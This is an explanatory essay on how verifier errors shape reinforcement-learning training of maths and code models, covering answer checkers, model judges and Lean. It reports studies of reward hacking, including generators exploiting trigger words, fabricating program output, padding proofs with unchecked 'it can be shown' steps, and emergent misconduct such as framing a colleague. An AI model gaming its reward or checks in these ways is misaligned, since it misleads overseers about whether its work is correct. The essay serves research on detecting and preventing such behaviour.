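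rate of change of p = −η × (J ÷ σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Here η sets the size of the updates. If J is positive, wrong solutions gradually disappear, and if it is negative, they come to dominate. If J is 0, the model drifts in no consistent direction. Training also changes nothing when p is exactly 1, because it can't reinforce a correct solution that the generator never writes. The researchers conclude that, as long as J is positive, random errors affect how fast a model learns but not where it ends up. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python using deliberately corrupted test results, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

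The two kinds of error aren't equally harmful, though. Gupta and Joshi report that when J was 0.3 in these experiments, the model scored 14.6 if most of the errors were false acceptances and 16.0 if most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 without errors. False rejections should matter more late in training, when nearly every solution is correct. According to the theory, doubling the training time cuts the remaining share of wrong solutions to about a quarter if the verifier makes no false rejections, but only halves it if the verifier makes some.

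### Can more training make up for noise?

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems, using unit tests as the reward. They gave each group of solutions a set probability of having all its test results reversed. This also reverses the group's advantages, so a 20% probability should reduce the average signal to 60% of its normal strength.

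Late in training, the model scored within one percentage point of the clean run's 89.0% at noise rates up to 20%, and two points below it at 30%. Its score dropped substantially at noise rates of 40% and above. With so few runs, the true drop in score at 20% noise could be as large as 2.9 points.

Reversing the results of individual solutions did more damage than reversing whole groups. At 10% noise, the best score was 86.4%, compared with 89.1% for whole groups and 90.0% for clean training. The way GRPO scales rewards probably explains this. If all 16 solutions in a group are correct but all are marked wrong, their rewards are equal and the group has no effect on training. If only one is marked wrong, it gets an advantage of −3.87, and training pushes the model strongly away from a correct solution. A verifier that reads each solution separately is likely to make the second kind of error.

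Other results also suggest that random noise can lower final accuracy. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that when small models were trained on GSM8K with random errors in the reward, sampling many more solutions per problem did not close the gap with training without those errors. This doesn't quite refute Rad and colleagues' prediction, which concerns unlimited training without a penalty for drifting from the original model. Gupta and Joshi point out that with such a penalty, training settles at a level that depends on J, so even unlimited training may not recover the loss.

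Tolerance for incorrect rewards also varies between models. In one study in their survey, a Qwen model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after clean training. A Llama model collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30%, even though J was still 0.4.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a model that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the generator's best score was 87.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it was 70.4%, and the generator improved only about half as much as it did with clean training. The researchers ran each judge once and can't say how much of the difference comes from the number of errors and how much from the kind of errors.

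### Errors that a generator can learn

When a verifier accepts one wrong solution along with the only right one, GRPO reinforces both equally, as it did with the two ways of simplifying 16/64. If the verifier errs at random, it will probably reject the same mistake in the next group, and the effects roughly cancel over many groups.

If the verifier always misses a certain mistake, training reinforces that mistake every time it appears. A false proof that is easier to write than a valid one will appear more often, and so receive more reinforcement in total.

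The verifier's measured error rate can therefore change completely during training, even if the verifier stays the same, because the proofs it reads change. Say it accepts any proof containing a certain phrase, and 1% of the generator's wrong proofs contain it. If the verifier makes no other errors, its false acceptance rate is 1% and its J is 0.99, which looks excellent. Once the generator has learned to use the phrase in every proof, the false acceptance rate is 100% and J is 0.

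### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding chosen errors to an otherwise exact verifier. They trained models to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, a task that a program can mark perfectly. They trained each model for 500 updates with a variant of GRPO, sampling four solutions per problem, and then measured its true accuracy on 500 new problems. Before training, the models got about one answer in five right.

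| Error added to the check | Qwen, 1.7 billion parameters | OLMo, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
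| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic false rejections mostly delayed learning, although OLMo had clearly not caught up after 500 updates when the verifier rejected half of the model's correct answers. Systematic false acceptances did far more harm. Some made accuracy plateau early, and others made it collapse.

The two trigger words had such different effects because of the behaviour that came with them. A model that learned to start with "Certainly" still did the sums, mostly correctly, but since every answer passed, training did not push it to improve. A model that learned to write "python" produced something that looked like a program and made up the program's output instead of doing the arithmetic.

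To predict such outcomes, Egashira and colleagues took the untrained model's solutions, computed their advantages with a perfect check, and averaged the advantages of the solutions containing a given trigger. A negative average means the trigger tends to accompany wrong answers. They trained OLMo once for each of 51 three-word triggers and found that the outcome depended on this average and on how often the model used the trigger before training.

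For example, the phrases "reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same negative average, −0.13 and −0.14. The first appeared in 12.8% of the untrained model's solutions, and rewarding it led the model to repeat its instructions endlessly and finish with 2% accuracy. The second appeared in 5.9% of solutions, and the model dropped it before learning to exploit it and reached 89% accuracy. Phrases that tended to accompany correct answers spread even if they were rare at first. In the two examples of this that the paper describes, accuracy levelled off at about 70%.

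So a verifier's error does damage when the generator already produces the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. A model that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python", so the flaw that had destroyed the other models had no effect on it. When the check accepted "python" only half the time, the models didn't learn to exploit it either. Chance can matter too. Gupta and Joshi cite a study with a model judge in which 5 of 10 runs collapsed, though the runs differed only in random seed.

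A verifier with a lower error rate can even do more harm to the model. When the check that accepted nearly correct answers was restricted to answers on one side of the true value, it accepted fewer wrong answers, but accuracy suffered more, apparently because the reward consistently pushed the model's answers in one direction, either too high or too low.

False rejections are usually less dangerous than false acceptances because the generator can learn to avoid them. In the most extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both eventually learned the arithmetic. But if a verifier rejects every valid proof in some branch of mathematics, the generator can't learn from any of them.

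### Mistakes shared between problems

A generator uses the same parameters for every problem, so rewarding a mistake on one problem can spread it to others. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) trained a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplications. The check accepted the right answer and one wrong answer for each problem, so the number of accepted errors was always the same. The experiment varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

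When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training reduced these errors from about 13% of accepted answers to 2.5%, and true accuracy reached 97.4%. A wrong answer that passes on one problem fails on the other 63, and those failures lower its probability on every problem, including the one that accepts it. When all the problems accepted the same wrong answer, such errors made up 16.0% of accepted answers on average, and true accuracy was 84.0%. Results varied widely between runs, and other training settings changed whether errors grew or shrank overall. But widely accepted errors always persisted more than isolated ones, except in a setting where training broke down.

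In the multiplication task, two repairs to the verifier that removed equally many errors led to accuracies up to 38 points apart. This is a toy task, but it suggests first fixing the flaws in a proof verifier that recur across problems. A verifier that misjudges one obscure lemma may do little harm, but one that accepts "it can be shown" in place of an argument rewards the same shortcut on every problem.

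Checks by a program can have loopholes like this too. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied puzzles in which a model has to find the rule that makes some trains go east, such as carrying a red car. A simple check applies the proposed rule to the trains in the puzzle, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name instead of finding a rule. A stricter check renames the trains first, which makes such a list useless. The researchers trained two copies of a model, one with each check. The copy trained with the simple check increasingly wrote answers that only that check accepted, and the other copy did not.

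### What happened to MiniMax's M2

MiniMax had the same problem with real proofs. While developing M2, the predecessor of M3, it trained a proof generator on scores from a single judge that used a rubric. The scores kept rising, and at first the training seemed to be working.

MiniMax then compared these scores with those of an independent scorer. It counted the proofs that got at least 0.7 out of 1 from the training judge but at most 0.3 from the independent scorer. Their share of all sampled proofs rose from about 2.9% to 8.0% during training. MiniMax calls this share the false-positive rate, but it isn't comparable with the false acceptance rates given earlier, which are shares of the wrong proofs only. The rate also depends on the independent scorer being right.

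The style of the proofs changed much more than these percentages did:

| | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a proof | 3,500 characters | 10,000 characters |
| Opens with "To prove" or "To solve" | about 80% | 10% |
| Opens with "We are given" | 10% | 90% |

Numbered step headings and sections titled "Verification" spread until 70–80% of the proofs had them. A longer proof is more likely to mention whatever the rubric asks for, and a section called "Verification" makes it look checked, but none of this makes the proof more correct. At the hardest points, the generator often wrote "it can be shown" or "after simplification" and skipped the derivation. Human readers easily noticed these gaps, but the judge sometimes gave such proofs high marks.

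MiniMax concluded that reward hacking tends to be a gradual shift in the generator's style. It is also hard to catch by testing the verifier before training, because the test proofs come from a generator that hasn't yet adapted to the verifier. Gupta and Joshi cite similar experiences with other model judges, including some that approved formulaic text containing no solution.

### Why the training log can't settle it

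MiniMax needed a second scorer to see what was wrong, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that outside information of some kind is always necessary. The verifier gives the same rewards whether every solution it accepts is correct or some are wrong, so the updates and everything in the training log are the same too. No analysis of the log can tell the two cases apart, and no adjustment based on the log alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct solutions.

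One remedy is to audit some of the accepted solutions for correctness and use the results to adjust the training updates. In a test with a language model, the verifier's reward had been rising while correctness fell, and the adjustment reversed the fall.

MiniMax now tracks nine warning signs, including proof length, repeated openings, the gap between training and test scores, and vague phrases at key steps. These can show that something has changed, but a longer proof might also be a better one, so a person or another model still has to read the proofs.

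### MiniMax's defences

For M3, MiniMax prioritized avoiding false acceptances over the judges' average accuracy, even if more correct proofs failed as a result. That is why it standardized the formatting, used three judges and counted only the lowest score. Using two different judge models makes it harder for the generator to adapt to one model's preferences. The judge without a rubric is meant to catch proofs that mention everything in the marking scheme but are invalid.

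The main benefit of counting the lowest score is that a generator that has found a way to fool one judge gains nothing unless it fools the others as well. J doesn't capture this benefit. For example, three judges that each accept 20% of wrong proofs and reject 10% of correct ones each have a J of 0.70. If their errors are independent and all three must approve, the false acceptance rate drops to 0.2³, or 0.8%, but the false rejection rate rises to 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. J is then 0.72, hardly better than before.

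The tests of judging panels showed that real judges share many of their errors, so three judges will let through more than 0.8%. A flaw that all three overlook is as easy to exploit as it was with one judge. MiniMax doesn't report runs with individual defences removed, so it's hard to know which ones helped.

A small amount of reliable checking can also help. Egashira and colleagues alternated their flawed checks with the perfect one. Using the perfect check once every ten updates was enough to turn a plateau into a delay. To prevent the collapse caused by "python", they needed it every second update. In most cases the models kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

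### Good enough, or destructive?

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) seems to contradict Plesner and colleagues. Zhu and Kang trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with an answer key made from the model's own wrong answers to each problem. Earlier work had found that such training did nearly as well as training on correct answers, but Zhu and Kang rechecked its data and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right.

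With these removed, a model trained on the wrong key scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on clean data, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on other contests. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. When half the key was wrong, several algorithms designed to cope with noise did no better than ordinary GRPO.

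The two studies used different kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues drew their errors afresh each time a problem came up, so a problem with reversed rewards in one round usually had correct ones in the next. The other study used wrong answer keys, which stay wrong every time the problem comes up. On a problem with a wrong key, every correct solution fails, so r is 1 and J = 1 − a − 1 = −a. If the model sometimes gives the key's wrong answer, a is above zero and the reward for that problem favors wrong solutions over correct ones. This happens fairly often when the key is made from the model's own mistakes.

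A key of random numbers did more damage in Zhu and Kang's experiments, leaving the model worse than before training. By the reasoning above, it should have been almost harmless, since hardly any solution would match it. One possible reason for the damage is that GRPO gives a very large advantage to the only accepted solution in a group, and with a random key that solution is a lucky guess.

Mistakes by human annotators cause similar losses. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries and found that 372 of them needed correcting. Across five models, training on the original version gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected one.

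A verifier is likely to repeat some of its errors. If it can't follow a particular argument, it will probably reject that argument every time. The level of error that Plesner and colleagues found tolerable was for errors redrawn at random, so it doesn't establish a safe limit for proof verifiers.

Gupta and Joshi reconcile most of the 58 studies by separating the kind of error a verifier makes from its error rate. The kind determines whether training slows down, stalls or collapses, and the rate determines how severe the effect is. Random errors mainly slow learning, errors tied to particular problems gradually reduce accuracy, and errors that the generator can learn to trigger cause plateaus and collapses. The distinction between kinds of error also helps explain the earlier failures in which generators exploited step scores or their own majority votes.

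The survey takes the distinction between random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues' experiments with simple arithmetic and applies it to much messier cases. The evidence is also narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a generator used a Qwen model, and Qwen models can improve with almost any reward. In one study, random rewards raised a Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, but they did little for models from other families or made them worse. Researchers still disagree about why, but some suspect the Qwen model had already seen the test problems.

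A verifier's accuracy matters to some extent. In another study, judges that were right at most 81% of the time made the generator worse than it was at the start, while judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. But a much more accurate verifier doesn't always help much. One that recognised correct answers far better than a standard rule improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

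### Can developers predict the damage?

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tried to predict which flawed scores would cause trouble. They chose a task where a program can compute both the right decision and the reasons for it. A set of access rules allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role. The model has to explain the decision by naming the features that mattered. The true score is high only if the model names the relevant features and leaves out the rest.

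One study trained 4-billion-parameter models on various simplified scores and tracked the true score throughout. One simplified score measured only whether the features named in an explanation were enough to determine the decision. Naming extra features never lowers that score, so the model learned to include unnecessary ones. In one example, it cited eight features when three were enough.

| Training reward | Final score on the training measure | Final true score |
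|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.731 |
| True score | – | 0.871 |
| Are the named features enough? | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Are the relevant features included? | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Is the decision right? | 1.000 | 0.714 |

A score is optimistic if it tends to exceed the true one. Both rewards that ignored padding were optimistic, and training on either made the explanations worse than before. Checking only the decision failed for a different reason. The model almost always got the decision right, so all its attempts earned the same reward, and it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 updates.

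Some flawed scores were harmless, including those from a language model judge. They could be too high or too low, but they still ranked better explanations above worse ones, which is all GRPO needs. The researchers therefore measured, before any training, how often each score ranked the worse of two explanations higher. This rate predicted which kind of failure would follow when combined with whether the score was too high and how quickly it reached its maximum in a short trial.

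The prediction covers the kind of failure but not its size. The reward for naming enough features did some harm compared with the true score in all ten further runs. The harm was statistically clear in seven, but its size varied for unexplained reasons. The experiments covered only one narrow task, models with about 4 billion parameters and one training method. The audit also relied on knowing the true score exactly. Developers of a proof verifier would have to use expert marks on a sample of proofs, and that sample might not contain the tricks a generator finds later.

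### Does reward hacking spread to other conduct?

A model that learns to cheat on one task might start to misbehave on others. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025), models learned to cheat on programming tasks and then also behaved badly in unrelated tests.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with openly available models. Most of the models learned to cheat, but cheating did not consistently lead to other misconduct. Models that had learned about the cheats from specially written documents averaged between 5.7% and 12.8% misconduct after training. Much of this came from one test, in which a model could frame a colleague, and one model did so 65% of the time. Reading the documents had already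 raised some models' rates before any reinforcement learning, so cheating can't account for all of the misconduct.

In these experiments, the researchers had told the models about the cheats, either in those documents or in the prompt, and the cheats broke the tests outright. A generator that drifts towards longer proofs and stock openings may not learn anything comparable about cheating.

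## When is an answer key or a formal proof checker the better judge?

The damage that exploitable verifiers do is a good reason to use a fixed program as the judge wherever possible. Answer-matching programs and formal proof checkers such as Lean are very reliable at their narrow jobs, and most of their mistakes come from converting the generator's work into a form they can process.

### Matching an answer to the key

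An answer-matching program looks for the final answer, usually in a box requested in the prompt. It strips out formatting, then compares the answer with the key as text, as a number within some tolerance, or as algebra. The answers 1/2 and 0.5 match as numbers but not as text, and x(x + 1) matches x² + x only if the program can do algebra.

Programs that check answers against a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers, because a correct answer can take many forms and a wrong one rarely matches the key by accident. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used programs accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the key. In another audit, 38.5% of about 226,000 rejected responses were correct. But these programs can also accept wrong answers. One accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct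 answer was 10,000 or more, presumably because its tolerance grew with the size of the number.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three matching programs on a 32-billion-parameter model's solutions to problems from four datasets. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were right, but on average the programs accepted only 86% of the right answers. A program can miss that 180 minutes is 3 hours, or that 90° is 0.5π. The programs rejected right answers more often when they came from stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers.

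The researchers then had a small language model recheck every answer the program rejected. A 7-billion-parameter generator trained this way averaged 57.3% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.0% using the program alone. Next they trained the small model to compare answers better. The small model improved on their tests, but the new generator's best average was only 55.6%. After about 450 updates, the generator had learned to output a single "{" or a long stretch of gibberish, which the small model accepted as correct, so the reward rose sharply while accuracy collapsed.

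A model that reviews only rejections can reduce false rejections, but any new mistake it makes is a false acceptance, which generators learn to exploit. One judge that gave verdicts without written reasoning resisted such exploitation, both in tests and in a training run. Verifiers of whole solutions did better when they reasoned first, but comparing two answers takes less reasoning. Huang and colleagues think written reasoning also gives the generator's text more chance to influence the verdict.

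### When the answer is a matrix

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two datasets. One has mostly numerical answers. In the other, called the Principia Collection, every answer is a more complex object, such as a matrix, a set or a piecewise function. The table shows average scores across mathematics and science benchmarks:

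| How training compared answers with the key | Mostly numerical answers | Complex objects |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Matching program | 28.7% | 16.3% |
| Small model trained to compare answers | 29.9% | 9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a general-purpose model | 30.5% | 31.8% |

The choice hardly matters for numbers but decides the outcome for complex objects. The matching program rejected −4in when the key had −4ni, partly because the key used an upright i. It also accepted wrong answers. People judged 168 cases where the program and OpenAI's o3 disagreed, and sided with the program in only 10. The published rates imply that the program made 70 false rejections and 88 false acceptances. The researchers had sampled equal numbers of both kinds of disagreement, so these counts don't show which error is more common.

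The small trained model agreed with people in 83% of the same cases, yet training a generator on its verdicts lowered the generator's score on the 2024 AIME from 12.5% to 0.4%. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can spoil training. A drop this large looks more like the result of an error the generator learned to exploit than of random noise.

GPT-OSS-120B had an advantage in this comparison because it also wrote the problems, and the key was whatever answer at least five of its eight solutions agreed on. The gains carried over to benchmarks from other sources, so they didn't come only from learning GPT-OSS's habits. But when a model writes the key and judges which answers match it, the reward is much closer to AI feedback than the term "answer key" suggests.

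### What Lean certifies

About a century ago, David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, points out that mathematicians don't write papers that way. Lean makes such formal proofs practical. Its kernel, a small core program, checks that every step follows and that the last one establishes the stated theorem. The kernel needs no answer key, and it rejects a proof with a gap even if the accompanying prose sounds confident.

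However, Lean checks a proof against the formal statement, not against what somebody meant by it. Suppose a model has to translate "there are infinitely many primes" into Lean. A correct translation is "for every number n, there is a prime larger than n". If the model leaves out "larger than n", the theorem becomes "for every number n, there is a prime", which can be proved by showing that 2 is prime. Lean accepts this proof because it is valid, even though the theorem is useless.

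Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for errors like this in five widely used sets of Lean problems. Their programs raised 4,833 warnings across 13 versions of these sets and proved that 398 were real faults. The versions overlap, so these numbers aren't error rates.

Some faults come from Lean's conventions. For example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0 and 2 − 3 + 3 is 3. Others are mistakes in translating problems into Lean. One problem assumed that no number smaller than N was a period of a certain sequence, but did not exclude 0, which trivially counts as a period in Lean. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, so any conclusion could be proved from them.

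Such faults can raise or lower scores. The researchers picked 20 problems that were impossible to prove as written, and two models solved none of them. After the researchers corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two. Conversely, an AI system called Aristotle "solved" problem 124 on a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős with a trivial proof, because the Lean version was weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the fault before then.

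The software around the kernel can have bugs too. In older versions of Lean, one command could report success without producing a proof that the kernel had checked. At least three published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning, relied on this bug. Developers have since fixed it and released a stricter program, comparator, for checking submitted proofs.

### How often the translation is faithful

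Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIProver*, measured the translation problem on 771 theorems, most of them from research papers. Each system had four attempts to translate a theorem and its proof into Lean:

| System | Lean accepted the file | Faithful statement and complete proof |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 92.2% | 41.9% |
| AIProver | 94.8% | 36.7% |
| Claude Code using AIProver | 100% | 79.8% |

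Claude Code completed the proof for almost every theorem it stated faithfully, so unfinished proofs don't explain its 50-point gap. *SHADOWBENCH* (Jana et al., 2026), another research-level benchmark, shows a similar gap. The best agent's Lean code compiled for 61.8% of statements, but only 11.2% had the intended meaning.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement is faithful to the original theorem, so Jana and colleagues used two leading language models as judges and required both to approve the statement in two different comparisons. A formal check of an informal theorem therefore still depends on an AI's judgement, which is unreliable. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 look for known translation faults, it found 91% of them, but only about a quarter of its warnings were correct.

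Translating an informal proof to grade it can also hide its errors. Jana and colleagues cite evidence that models, when translating, often fix invalid steps without flagging them. Given the earlier false proof about multiplying primes and adding 1, a competent translator might well write the standard correct argument instead, and Lean would accept it. The generator would then get full marks for the false proof. Jana and colleagues know of no reliable test for whether a Lean proof follows the original argument.

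### Training on Lean's verdicts

These problems mostly disappear if the generator writes in Lean from the start and somebody else has supplied the statement. The reward is 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way. It searches for Lean proofs, and reinforcement learning makes the steps of successful proofs more likely. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) calls it the pioneering system of its kind, and it reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 IMO.

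A model translated AlphaProof's training problems, while people translated the contest problems by hand. The contest problems needed more care because a mistranslation could have made the medal meaningless. A mistranslated training problem does little harm, because a valid proof of the wrong theorem is still good practice.

If the generator writes the theorem statement as well as the proof, Lean's verdict alone is a bad reward, because the easiest way to earn it is to state an easier theorem. Jana and colleagues therefore gave a complete proof of the wrong theorem a reward of 0.30, an unfinished proof of the right one 0.50, and a complete proof of the right one at least 0.90. To decide whether the theorem was right, they used Lean to try to prove that it and a reference version implied each other. This works only for theorems that already have a trusted Lean version.

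### What recent formalisations change

Until recently, the main objection to Lean was the labour of writing everything in it. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) reports that dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. According to Jana and colleagues, this took six billion output tokens, and mathematicians supplied the target statements. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) describes a larger job, formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, whose published proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, finished in 24 days and found errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments.

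So a proof that matters enough can now be checked mechanically within weeks, however long it is. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, which is harder for some theorems than for others. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line using only whole numbers. The classification of finite simple groups has to define every group it lists, including 26 exceptional ones, and a mistake in any of those definitions would change the theorem.

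Palomar, a registry of Lean proofs that opened in August 2026, checks each proof mechanically and has an AI model review whether the formal statement fairly represents the informal one. Under Palomar's policy, the model's review does not count as an expert review, as *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) notes. But comparing the two statements is a much smaller task for a model than judging the whole proof.

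Formal search can also solve some open problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's system AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, two of which had been open for 56 years. The computing cost was a few hundred dollars per problem. *Eureka* (2026) notes that a basic loop, in which a model writes a proof and Lean checks it, could solve the same nine problems, though at greater cost on the hardest ones. The successes were mostly in areas where Lean's library of existing mathematics is well developed.

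Nine out of 353 is a low success rate, but mathematicians spent little time reading the failures. In a separate effort, DeepMind had experts grade 200 candidate solutions to Erdős problems, written by a model in ordinary language. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that only 6.5% were "meaningfully correct", so experts read about 187 others to find 13 good ones. Lean can't do all the filtering, however. According to Aarhus University, one of its mathematicians picked suitable problems for AlphaProof Nexus, validated its solutions and helped write readable versions of the proofs.

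Lean is still an expensive judge for training a generator that writes in ordinary language. Jana and colleagues put the cost of one translation attempt at $0.32 for AIProver alone and $1.55 with Claude Code. A training run with 16 proofs for each of 10,000 problems would need 160,000 translations. At one attempt per proof, these would cost about $51,000 with AIProver alone or $248,000 with Claude Code. Most of the cheaper system's attempts would also fail or change the theorem. A verifier that reads the proof directly is less exact, but it always returns a score.

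### Votes propose, Lean decides

One way to run fewer formal checks is to check only the most promising answer. In *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the generator attempts each problem eight times, and the most common answer becomes the candidate. A set of models translates the claim that this answer is correct into Lean and tries to prove it. If the proof succeeds, the solutions with that answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

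If there is no proof, the answer may be wrong or the translation may have failed. The method then ignores the majority and rewards the remaining answers according to how common they are among themselves. In the earlier group of eight attempts to simplify 36/64, the majority answer was 3/4. Lean can't prove that, so the fallback applies:

| Answer | Attempts | Advantage with a plain vote | Advantage with JURY-RL |
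|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 (wrong) | 5 | +0.77 | −0.03 |
| 9/16 (right) | 2 | −1.29 | +1.20 |
| 9/14 (wrong) | 1 | −1.29 | −2.26 |

Training no longer reinforces the bogus cancellation, but barely discourages it. The correct answer benefits only because it was the more common of the other two answers. If two attempts had got 9/14 and only one had got 9/16, the correct solution would have had the lowest advantage in the group.

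Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 competition problems without using the known answers. These are the average scores on nine benchmarks in mathematics, coding and general skills:

| Source of the reward | Qwen3, 1.7B | Llama 3.2, 3B | Qwen2.5, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 32.6% | 30.9% | 41.4% |
| A language model as judge | 34.0% | 30.9% | 41.6% |
| JURY-RL | 35.4% | 31.9% | 43.9% |
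| Answer key | 35.6% | 31.5% | 43.9% |

JURY-RL did about as well as training with the answer key. Its fallback for cases where Lean was inconclusive mattered more for the two smaller models. With no reward in those cases, they averaged 33.5% and 30.6%, close to their scores with plain voting, while the largest model still averaged 43.2%. When the researchers rewarded the majority answer instead, the largest model averaged only 34.2%, well below plain voting.

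Of the answers that passed the Lean check, 84.5% were right, compared with 75.9% of those the language model approved. The researchers trace the wrong answers that passed the Lean check to the models that prepare the statement, not to Lean's kernel. The Lean check also rejected more right answers, passing 88.0% of them compared with the language model's 96.1%.

Like an answer key, JURY-RL can reward a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning, because it uses Lean to verify the answer and not the generator's solution. For example, a solution that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the 6s would still earn full reward.

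### What still takes a reader

Lean rejects a proof with the right idea and one gap, just as it rejects a page of nonsense. Jana and colleagues' graded reward gives partial credit, but for a well-formed file and a faithful statement, not for a good idea. A grader with a rubric can give four points out of seven for showing that a sequence is bounded, even if the rest of the proof fails. On hard problems, such partial progress may be the only difference between the attempts in a group.

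Lean's error messages partly help with diagnosis, because they show exactly where a proof breaks and what remains to be proved. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that experts found this useful even when the search failed, because they could focus on the unproved parts. But the same error can mean that the idea is hopeless, that the library lacks a lemma, or that the code is clumsy. Telling these apart requires understanding the argument, as does suggesting a different approach.

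A formal check also doesn't make a proof understandable. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, long the most famous open question about prime numbers, found while working with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that attempts to get a readable version from Claude had produced more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published only the code. Quanta expected mathematicians to accept the proof once Lean experts had checked the code, probably before anyone fully understood it. A reward based on whether Lean accepts a proof doesn't train a generator to write more readable proofs, whereas a verifier can give a lower score to a proof that is impossible to follow.

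In many subjects, there is nothing for Lean to check. Even within mathematics, a new field may lack the formal definitions needed to state its theorems. Outside mathematics, the difficulty is usually deciding what statement Lean should check. Lean could confirm a dosage calculation for a patient on warfarin, but it couldn't determine whether the answer warns enough about bleeding or whether the patient will understand it.
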